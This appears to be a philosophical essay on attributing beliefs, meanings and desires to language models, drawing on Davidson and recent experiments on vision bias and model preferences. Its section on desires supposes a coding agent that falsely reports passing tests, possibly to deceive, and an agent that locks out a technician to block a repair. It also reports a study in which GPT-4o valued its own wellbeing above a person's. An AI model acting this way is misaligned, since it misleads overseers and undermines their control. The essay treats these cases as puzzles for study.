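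The sceptic could try to explain the results by some other single quantity, such as a tendency to say "yes", but a constant bias would affect every patient equally. It would change α without helping anyone predict *which* patients the model screens. For example, the option that counts as acting always comes first in the prompts that Smolin and Wilder publish, so a model that favoured first options would act too often.

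It is harder to rule out that *z* is a degree of belief in something else. It could be the model's estimate of how ill the patient is in general, or of how much a doctor would worry about them. The calculator has no other beliefs about kidneys, such as that people have two of them or that they filter blood, so on Davidson's view its 0.30 is not a belief about kidney disease. A language model can have these background beliefs, but the 16 prompts do not test for them.

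Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers. They say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that language models have beliefs, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. Even so, the strongest models on these tasks are "predicted sufficiently well", on a reasonable reading of that phrase. On the constitutive reading of interpretivism, that amounts to having a degree of belief, and on the evidential reading it is good evidence of one.

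To find out what the belief is about, an interpreter could give the model the same prompts about diabetes and high blood pressure in the same patients. If the interpreter needed a different number to predict the answers about each disease, that would support attributing a belief about kidney disease in particular. If one number predicted all the answers equally well, it would be better to say that the model believes the patient is unwell.

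## Find what in the world the system is responding to

Even if an interpreter can match one degree of belief to the words "kidney disease" and another to "diabetes", the model's words may not be about kidneys. The interpreter has seen only text going in and out, and has assumed that "kidney" means kidney because it does in English. Davidson argued, in criticising the Turing test, that nobody was entitled to assume this about a machine.

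### What Turing's Test hides

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, first removes the person from the test, because we might count something as a thinker even if we could easily tell it from a human being, and because a trick that fools an interrogator for five minutes shows little. In his *Modified Test*, the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking.

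His objection applies to both versions:

1. Typed replies show that the object thinks only if it means something by them.
2. The interrogator can tell that it means something only by telling what it means.
3. To tell what it means, the interrogator has to know how its words are connected with things and events in the world.
4. The test hides those connections.
5. So the test cannot show whether the object thinks.

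Step 2 depends on the test hiding whether the creature is a person, which leaves its particular thoughts as the only evidence that it thinks. Outside the test, Davidson accepts that we can usually tell that a creature thinks just by seeing that it is a man or a woman. Scholars similarly knew that Egyptian hieroglyphs meant something long before anyone could read them, because they knew that people had carved them.

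Davidson grants that a machine's good grammar and apparent knowledge of the world can't be an accident. Some thought must lie behind its replies, but that thought may be the programmer's. A programmer who understands English could give the machine rules that connect words only with other words. We would be right to find meaning in its sentences, although the machine meant nothing by them. Davidson argues in a companion essay that reading the program wouldn't help either, because a program describes how to handle symbols and doesn't specify what they stand for.

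Davidson objects that Turing's test hides too much of what is outside the machine, whereas other critics often complain that Turing looked only at outward behaviour. Davidson would modify the test again by bringing the machine into the open, where the interrogator can watch it deal with things they both encounter.

### Triangulation

Any response has many causes. When a robot with a camera outputs "dog", the causes include the dog, the light it reflects, the pattern on the camera's sensor and the numbers the sensor passes on. If we study only the robot, it is hard to see why the word should be about the dog and not about the pattern on the sensor.

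A second observer narrows down what the robot is responding to. If you say "dog" on the same occasions as the robot, the chain of causes behind your word runs through your eyes, not the robot's camera, and the two chains meet at the dog. Davidson calls this arrangement, in which two creatures respond to each other and to the same object, *triangulation*. Once you and the robot agree about dogs, you can also call it a mistake when the robot outputs "dog" for a fox.

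The two chains also meet at the dog's fur and at the side of the dog that faces you both, so triangulation does not pick out a unique object. An interpreter still needs charity and observations on more occasions to decide between "dog" and "fur". Triangulation does rule out everything on the robot's side of the camera.

This is why Davidson thinks an object's body matters. The object must be able to respond to many of the features the interpreter can notice, and the interpreter must be able to see that it does. It doesn't need human sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things sighted people do. It also doesn't need to be made of flesh. Davidson would not change his mind about a friend's thoughts if he learned that the friend was made of silicon. But very large differences in what two creatures can perceive, or in how they move, limit what either can find out about the other.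 Davidson treats having thoughts as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

### Swampman and the need for a history

Suppose the interrogator finds that the object uses words just as he does, and outputs "That's a dog" whenever a dog is near. If the object were a person, he could conclude that it means *dog* by "dog", because we can assume that a person learned the word by encountering dogs. But an engineer may have given the machine a program and sensors that produce the sentence. According to Davidson, a computer that has never encountered a dog can't mean *dog* by "dog".

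He supports this with an example from Hilary Putnam. A speaker has never met a dog, but has met many "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When the speaker sees his first dog, he says "That's a dog." His habits of speech match ours, but his word "dog" refers to cogs, so he is mistaken.

In Davidson's most famous example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman seems to recognise Davidson's friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denies that it has any thoughts. His reason is that it has never had any dealings with the things its words seem to be about, not that its origin is strange.

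Swampman is awkward for anyone who combines Davidson's views with a purely predictive version of interpretivism. If you assumed that Swampman had Davidson's beliefs, you could predict its behaviour as well as you could have predicted Davidson's the day before. Swampman therefore has beliefs from its first moment, by the standard of being "usefully and voluminously predictable". An interpreter has to decide whether a belief's history is part of what makes it that belief or only evidence about it.

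The history of an AI system is easier to discover than Davidson expected. He thought an interpreter would have to watch an artefact for a long time, unless someone supplied its history. A language model's developers can often supply it, because they chose the training data. Even when a conversation has just begun, the model's weights have a history from training.

### Thought without contact or senses

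Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that some concepts need a causal tie to their objects. If John has met Bob, and an exact duplicate of John has met a duplicate of Bob, each thinks about the man he met, however alike their brains are. But Kuczynski denies that this holds for every concept. He thinks a brain that had always lived in a vat couldn't think about Socrates, but could dream about a four-legged creature running, because having the concept of a leg only requires knowing what legs do. The brain could also be as good at mathematics as anyone.

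Kuczynski thinks a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid. If someone insisted that this brain grasped no propositions, he would conclude that intelligence is something other than skill with propositions.

The mathematical case is stronger than the case of the leg because the number two doesn't lead to a similar regress. Knowing what legs do involves knowing about walking and animals, and Davidson would ask how the brain came to have those concepts. Kuczynski mostly relies on readers to share his intuition that it has them.

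Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether anything could think without ever having been able to sense. Avicenna explored a related case in the eleventh century when he imagined a man created floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still affirm that he existed. Chalmers calls a thinker with no senses a *pure thinker*. He finds no contradiction in the idea and no scientific result that rules it out.

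A being that can only think could do arithmetic, think "I exist", and speculate that something causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp what red or dancing is, and it couldn't think about Barack Obama or water, because it would have no connection with them. If it could also exchange text, it could learn the name "Obama" from others and think about him. It would still have only a partial grasp of "red", like someone who has read all about colours in a black and white room.

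Chalmers argues only that the lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think. Neither he nor Kuczynski undermines Davidson's point about the interrogator's evidence. A brain in a vat may well be thinking about legs, but someone who could see only its electrical activity would have no way to find out. An interpreter therefore still has to look at the world outside the system to identify beliefs about particular people, places, substances and visible qualities, but can learn a good deal about beliefs about sums from the typed answers alone.

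### Whether text passes on its writers' contact with the world

Saul Kripke's picture of how names refer explains how people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. People who have never been to Canberra got its name from others, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to the city. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him.

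Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) that language models can join such chains. Joining a chain requires continuing the existing use of a name. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you start a new chain. Kripke thought that a person continues the old chain by intending to use the name as others do. Koch thinks a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.

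Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses those texts as data about which words follow which, not as statements. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what the philosophers meant. The comparison is a little unfair. The count of "and" would be the same if Kant had written the opposite of what he believed, but a model trained on texts that named Perth as Australia's capital would probably answer "Perth". Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which he defends as a summary of public documents. Another reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it.

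### The library view and the problem of new names

Perhaps a model's words can have meaning without the model being a speaker in any chain. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* develops a view that Lederman and Mahowald call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, models are cultural technologies that pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do, and they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the copy is about Shakespeare, although no one meant to make it. The copy's meaning is *derivative*, because it comes from what the biographer meant.

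Lederman and Mahowald argue that sentences nobody has written before can also have derivative meaning when a model produces them. Suppose a program takes a sentence and replaces each name with another drawn at random from a collection of texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words come from human writing, and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. A language model does something similar on a larger scale. It produces intelligible text because people wrote intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if developers trained it on gibberish.

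New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed after the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human writer had used it for him, so there is no earlier use to copy the reference from. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it. Nobody could have written about that picture before the model drew it.

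A defender of the library view could look for human intentions elsewhere, but Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each candidate:

- People who rate answers during post-training: models without that training can apparently do the same task.
- The developers: one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the first model's new names referred and the second's didn't.
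- The user: a random process might happen to produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer.
- The reader: if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and always came before rain, we could learn from it, but it wouldn't be an English word.

Interpretivists can say that the model intends to use "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, which would remove the puzzle. The example is also weaker than it looks, because the surrounding description is in ordinary words and the new name could get its reference from that description.

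The typed picture is better evidence, and it suggests a modest kind of triangulation, because the user and the model both respond to the picture. If the model calls the left-hand tower "Bram", the user can delete that tower, then ask how many remain and whether Bram is still standing. So even a text-only model shares something with its interpreter, namely the text in front of them. This is enough to test what some of the model's words are about, but not to show that any of them are about dogs or kidneys.

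### Meaning that comes from the designers

Wheeler thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true ones. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When the bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. If his thermostat is working and displays 70.3 degrees, the display is true. A language model likewise does what its makers designed it to do. On his view, an exact duplicate of the model that came together by accident, a "Swampman" model, would produce the same strings, but none of them would be true.

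The case of the two development teams also counts against this account, because the account makes the meaning of a model's words depend on what its makers had in mind. A more important limitation for an interpreter is that the thermostat displays a truth without believing anything. Similarly, if Wheeler is right, the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false when a model outputs it, but it doesn't follow that the model is mistaken. Davidson said of a very similar situation that the programmer, not the machine, had supplied the meaning.

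Wheeler suggests that a model without access to the world still achieves a "virtual shared world" through its training. That phrase describes the result well, but it doesn't identify anything the interpreter can observe, whereas in Davidson's triangle both parties can check the object they are responding to.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that neither texts nor designers can supply what is missing. If someone tells you that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in both cases. In their view, when we find a model's sentences meaningful, we are pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell an English sentence. They call the result *ersatz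 meaning* and accept that we can learn a lot from it.

The point about "bat" holds only for the numbers the network starts with. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so the internal state for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the one in a sentence about cricket.

A second argument concerns a hypothetical community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistical patterns as ours, training on them would produce the same weights and outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model responds to the patterns and not to what the words mean.

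Such a community is harder to imagine than it seems. If "dog" in English* meant *cat*, people would write that dogs meow, and the patterns would change. Only a carefully contrived reinterpretation would keep the patterns the same. Even if such a community existed, Kripke's followers could say that its model meant what its writers meant, and that our model meant what our writers mean. Chalmers describes how two physically identical systems on different planets could use "water" for different liquids because the texts they received were about different liquids. The English* argument shows that patterns alone don't fix meaning, but patterns with a history still might.

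Text therefore seems to give a system enough contact with the world to have the kind of beliefs people get from books, provided the system has beliefs at all. But a text-only model's answers about Australia depend on the country only through what people write. If Australia's government moved to Sydney tonight, the model would keep naming Canberra as the capital until someone wrote about the move and the text reached it. An interpreter could say that the model believes something about Canberra, but not that it sees anything there.

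### What would show that a model sees something

Many current models take images as well as text. An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, and no one knows whether the model has any visual experience. Below, "sees" means only that the model gets information about a thing from how it looks and can use that information.

General knowledge about appearances isn't evidence of seeing. Chalmers reports research in which models trained only on text about colours arranged them in almost the same way as models that also took images. A text-only model can therefore know that crimson is closer to scarlet than to navy. The evidence has to concern a particular object, and three kinds are useful:

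1. *Tracking.* The model's report changes when the object changes in the relevant respect, and stays the same when other things change.
2. *A shared target.* The model and the interpreter are responding to the same thing. The interpreter can check this by asking the model to point to it, draw a box around it or pick it up.
3. *Errors that follow appearances.* The model goes wrong where the thing is small, distant or badly lit, or looks like something else.

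The interpreter also has to rule out other sources of the answer, such as a caption, a file name or what the model already knows. If a model is shown a photograph of an ordinary dog and correctly answers that the dog has four legs, it could have given the same answer with the legs out of frame.

### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how models answer questions about images that conflict with common knowledge. They altered pictures to give dogs a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered flags, chess sets, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

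Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered images and 2.12% on the animals. Across all the tasks, 75.70% of their answers matched what common knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

A wrong count could mean that the model misperceived the picture or that it answered from expectation. The two explanations predict different results:

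| Evidence | Misperceiving | Answering from expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Spread around the true number | Mostly the usual number |
| Where errors occur | Small, faint or crowded parts | Familiar things with an unusual feature |
| Sharper images | Fewer errors | Little difference |
| Removing clues to what the thing is | No improvement | Fewer errors |

Most of the results fit the right-hand column. Changing the resolution made little difference. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. Adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points. A simple classifier given the output of the models' vision components could count the legs with 95.26% accuracy, so that output contained the information needed to count them.

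Appearances still had some effect. The models did worse on car logos than on shoe logos (0.44% versus 17.57%), perhaps because a logo takes up less space in a picture of a car than in a picture of a shoe.

The optical illusions separate the explanations most clearly. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. A person fooled by the illusion calls them unequal, and the look of the picture explains the error. Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the two circles really were unequal. The models got only 23.74% of the altered illusions right, because they mostly gave the textbook answer for the original. They seem to have recognised the illusion and recalled the solution rather than being fooled by how the picture looked.

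The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because expectation can change how things look. People see the inside of a hollow mask as a face that sticks out, even when they know it is hollow. But people can count a dog's legs correctly whatever number they expect, so this kind of illusion is a poor explanation for the models' mistakes.

### Where newer models stand

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They made 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows it with a different number, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions with four options.

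| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, an open model | Not in the summary figures | 64.6% |

In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. The two studies used different images, so comparing their figures doesn't measure progress. The 16 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026. Reasoning mode was off in the main test, but letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average.

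On average, the models gave the usual number for 91.6% of the ordinary images and 39.1% of the altered ones, so they were only about 2.3 times as likely to give the usual answer when it was true as when it was false. This ratio roughly measures how much an answer depends on the picture. For the human majority, it is at least 39. So even when a model correctly answers that an ordinary dog has four legs, an interpreter has only weak grounds for saying that it *sees* that the dog has four legs, though much better grounds for saying that it sees a dog.

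Alzahrani and colleagues also tested where the expectation comes from. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so recognising the subject in the picture seems to be what prompts the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So did a warning that some images were altered and that the model should count only what it saw. The models miscounted far more often when parts were missing than when there were extra ones.

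They conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention to the relevant parts when it answered correctly than when it didn't. But directly boosting that attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best setting for each model, so lack of attention can explain only part of the problem. Prompts that direct a model to a particular area can sometimes do more. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) found that such prompts can remove the learned bias in two open models.

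In the typical error, the model wrongly believes that this dog has four legs because dogs usually do. An interpreter can attribute this mistake because the model shares our beliefs about dogs and correctly identifies this one. Saying that the model "saw four legs" would explain the error incorrectly and suggest the wrong remedy, such as a sharper image.

These experiments also used pictures rather than real dogs. Image generators made most of the pictures, so there was no five-legged dog at the third corner of the triangle. The model and the interpreter shared a picture instead, and the model could see at most what the picture showed.

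### Agents and robots

Interpreting a robot that acts and sees the results comes closest to Davidson's final version of the test. Suppose a red mug is to the left of a blue one on a table, and someone asks the robot for the red mug. The interpreter can cover the robot's camera, swap the mugs, uncover the camera and repeat the request. If the robot now reaches to the right, its action tracks the red mug's position. If it reaches to the left, picks up the blue mug, puts it down and tries the other one, it has responded to the difference between the mug it was asked for and the mug it found.

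Action helps show what a system is responding to, because it is hard to act successfully by repeating what people write. No text records where a particular mug is now. Action also identifies the target more precisely than words do. A robot that grips the mug's handle is not responding only to a pattern on its sensor. Each attempt also adds to the history that Davidson wanted, as long as the robot learns from it.

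An agent that works through software also shares a world with its interpreter, though a narrower one. If the agent reports that a meeting is at three o'clock, the interpreter can move the meeting to four in the calendar without telling the agent, and see whether it checks the calendar before sending the invitations. The calendar entry is the third corner of the triangle, the object that both of them respond to. The agent's contact with the meeting itself is as indirect as a text-only model's contact with Canberra.

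The same evidence can still fit more than one interpretation. A robot that brings the blue mug when asked for the red one may have misjudged the colour under a yellow lamp. Or it may have seen the colour correctly and brought the blue mug because the red one was dirty. To choose between these explanations, the interpreter has to work out what the robot is trying to do.

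## Attribute desires and intentions along with beliefs

A robot that brings the blue mug when asked for the red one may have a false belief about the colour or an aversion to dirty cups. Its action fits both explanations because what it does depends on both its beliefs and its desires. Stalnaker therefore defines each attitude in terms of the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his definition of desire, on which to want something is, roughly, to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An interpreter has to assume something about one attitude to identify the other.

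### One reply, two explanations

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, finishes a job and tells the user that all the tests passed, when in fact two failed. The agent may be mistaken, believing that they all passed and wanting to give an accurate report. Or it may be deceptive, believing that two failed and wanting the user to accept the work anyway.

The interpreter can find out which by copying the conversation and changing one attitude at a time. In one copy, the agent finds a log of the two failures in a file that the user doesn't seem to have opened. In another, the user has already accepted the work and only wants to know whether to run the tests again.

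| | Original conversation | Agent finds the log | User has already accepted the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | "All passed" | Reports two failures | "All passed" |
| Deceptive agent | "All passed" | "All passed" | Probably reports two failures |

The same problem arises with degrees of belief. Suppose an agent reruns the tests before delivering its work. If *p* is its credence that there is a fault, and a missed fault is *k* times as bad as the trouble of a rerun, then rerunning makes sense when *p* × *k* is greater than 1. A credence of 0.1 with *k* = 20 explains the rerun, and so does 0.6 with *k* = 3. The experiments on latent belief avoided this problem by stating in the prompt how bad each outcome would be, which assumes that the model adopts those values.

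Davidson draws on a solution by Frank Ramsey that doesn't require the interpreter to know either attitude in advance:

1. Find two outcomes, X and Y, such that the agent prefers X.
2. Find an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself, and for which it is indifferent between "X if it happens, Y if it doesn't" and the reverse. The agent must consider the event as likely as not.
3. Give X a value of 1 and Y a value of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome, Z, and a gamble on X or Y that depends on this event, Z has a value of 0.5.
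4. Use these values to measure other beliefs. If the agent is indifferent between Z and "X if the tests passed, Y if they didn't", its credence that they passed is 0.5.

The method works only if the agent's preferences are consistent, which is an open question for language models.

### Davidson on shared values

In "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986), Davidson imagines a woman selling her house who wonders which of two buyers wants it more. He argues that we already have a basis for comparing different people's desires, because we use our own values to work out what other people want.

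Interpreters try to find other people's beliefs consistent and true, and Davidson thinks that similar pressures apply to desires. One is to find desires consistent. If someone seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, we tend to suppose that they changed their mind, or that they were comparing more than three things, such as water at breakfast and water after a run. The other is to find agreement, so we presume that what makes us value something will usually make others value it too, though other evidence can override this. Davidson regards this presumption as a condition of interpreting anyone correctly, not as a psychological discovery.

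He accepts that people can differ more in their preferences than in their beliefs. It is also easier to understand someone who disagrees with us about a particular act than someone who disagrees about general principles.

The argument for agreement is that we identify other people's attitudes with our own sentences, which get their meaning from the part they play in our own thoughts, feelings and actions. If a sentence played a completely different part in someone else's life, it would be the wrong one for identifying their attitudes. But this argument seems to require less agreement about values than Davidson suggests. A torturer and a doctor can share nearly all their beliefs about pain, including what causes it and how people behave when they feel it, while wanting opposite things. Their shared beliefs are enough to show that both have desires about pain.

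Davidson also points out that choices don't reveal how strong one person's desires are compared with another's. If we doubled every number we assign to the strength of someone's desires, we would predict the same choices. An experiment can therefore show that a model prefers one outcome to another, and how strong that preference is relative to its preference for a third, but the model's choices alone can't show that it desires an outcome more strongly than its user does.

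### If a system's values are unlike ours

Suppose an agent in charge of a server room wants it to be as cold as possible, and not as a means to anything else. Nobody else has this desire, but an interpreter could still discover it. The agent turns down the thermostat, shuts the door and cancels a repair to the heater. When it learns that the thermometer is broken, it asks for another one. This behaviour makes sense because the agent shares our beliefs about temperature and, like us, prefers whatever helps it get what it wants. The interpreter can identify the strange desire against this ordinary background, just as it can identify a false belief. Interpretation would fail if the agent cooled the room on Monday and heated it on Tuesday, with no difference in its evidence and no further aim that explained the change.

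Charity about values is also risky. If the agent locks out a technician, an interpreter who expects it to share human values might assume it mistook the technician for an intruder. That may be right, but the interpreter should also test whether the agent locked the door to stop the repair.

As Smith and colleagues note, animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can guess their desires and often infer their beliefs from what they do. We have no such list of desires for language models. Training shapes a model to reduce its error, but the model may not want to do so, just as evolution shapes animals for genetic fitness but an animal may not want to maximise it.

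### What a chatbot wants

On Goldstein and Lederman's version of interpretivism, a chatbot has whatever desires help us predict its actions. "It wants to predict text" is a poor candidate, because we can't use it to predict which of many plausible replies the chatbot will give. "It wants to help the user" and "it wants to please the user" are more useful, and they lead to different predictions. If a user hoping for praise submits a bad essay, a chatbot that wants to help should point out the faults, while one that wants to please should praise the essay.

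Cappelen and Dever argue directly from language models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, instead ask whether models satisfy existing theories of belief and desire. They think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and they find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Their caution seems justified, because a single suggestion is weak evidence of a goal. If a chatbot recommends a steak restaurant, we also need to know whether it would recommend a different restaurant if it learned that the user is a vegetarian.

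Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, starts from people's reasons for speaking. People usually ask a question when they want to find something out and think the other person might be able to tell them. This suggests a simple test for a chatbot that asks which version of a program the user has. If it wants to know, its advice should depend on the answer, and it should not ask when the user has already said.

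Language agents give an interpreter more evidence of desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent in the simulated town of Smallville. Its initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. Without the goal, they argue, little would connect these conversations. This is better evidence of a desire than a single suggestion, because many different actions contributed to one result. An obstacle would test the interpretation further. If someone locked the hall, an agent that wanted the party should look for another place to hold it.

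The agent also seems to have an *intention*, a settled commitment to do something. Someone can want both to give a party and to spend the same evening alone. Once they intend to give the party, they send invitations and avoid other plans for that evening. An interpreter should look for such follow-through before attributing an intention.

Some philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If so, a system that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely out of duty, taking no pleasure in it, and still want to do what duty required.

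### Whether models have consistent preferences

The largest claims about what models want come from experiments in which they choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

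They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness in the choices. On this model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, so a good fit means that 1,000 numbers predict a much larger number of choices.

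The fit was better for larger models. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time.

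Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives but let the model say it was indifferent. GPT-4o then valued lives in different countries equally. They also gave five models 180 survey questions about values and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from different countries.

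A forced choice can make an indifferent subject appear to have a preference. Adding a neutral option doesn't settle the question either, because a biased model might have learned to say that all lives count equally. Slightly improving one option could help to distinguish indifference from bias. If GPT-4o doesn't care whether ten Americans or ten Japanese people survive, it should choose eleven Americans over ten Japanese people, but if it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should still choose the Japanese people.

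Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used similar reasoning on a larger scale. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying one important feature. After removing ambiguous cases, they had 100 of these "ladders". They had models choose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and statement, a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

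| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made a larger difference than model size, and the largest model was not the most consistent. The test is strict because even a small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If the seven choice rates were all different and randomly ordered, only one ordering in 5,040 would pass. The models are therefore far from random, although a model that always chose the ladder's statement would also pass without being sensitive to the improvements.

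Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption using *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models violated this condition significantly on every dataset, and no single ranking with the same kind of random noise on each choice could explain the violations. The preferences remained significantly intransitive when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

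A mixture of rankings can produce this pattern. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C in 60% of runs, and C above A above B in the other 40%. It always chooses A over B, but chooses A over C only 60% of the time. Choices can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, so this is consistent with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. A single ranking may summarise a model's preferences well and still leave out something systematic. The different rankings could belong to different characters, or to one subject that weighs considerations differently on different occasions, as a person does when tired or hungry.

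### Whether the preferences guide action

Even when a model makes consistent choices about money, it can be unclear what it prefers. *What Do LLMs Want?* analyses allocation games in which most models divide the money equally. On a standard model of fairness, a person loses β units of value for each dollar by which they are better off than someone else. Giving the other person a dollar loses one unit of value but narrows the gap by two dollars, so it is worthwhile only if β is more than 0.5. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people usually show in experiments, but hiding the social context shifted the models towards keeping more of the money.

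That change fits a desire to be fair, since a model that doesn't know another person is involved has nobody to be fair to. It also fits a desire to give the answer people approve of, if the model recognises the usual game and knows what answer they expect. An experimenter could separate these explanations by disguising the game while keeping it clear that another person will receive less.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for what they say they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over outcomes such as saving members of various species or adopting various policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an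 imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
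| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent for other tasks) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't lead them to do it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' own summary, adds that even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, the models did no better work than when no outcome was stated. The researchers conclude that we should assume these models lack desires until there is evidence that they have them.

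One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes affected the work in the same setting, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning.

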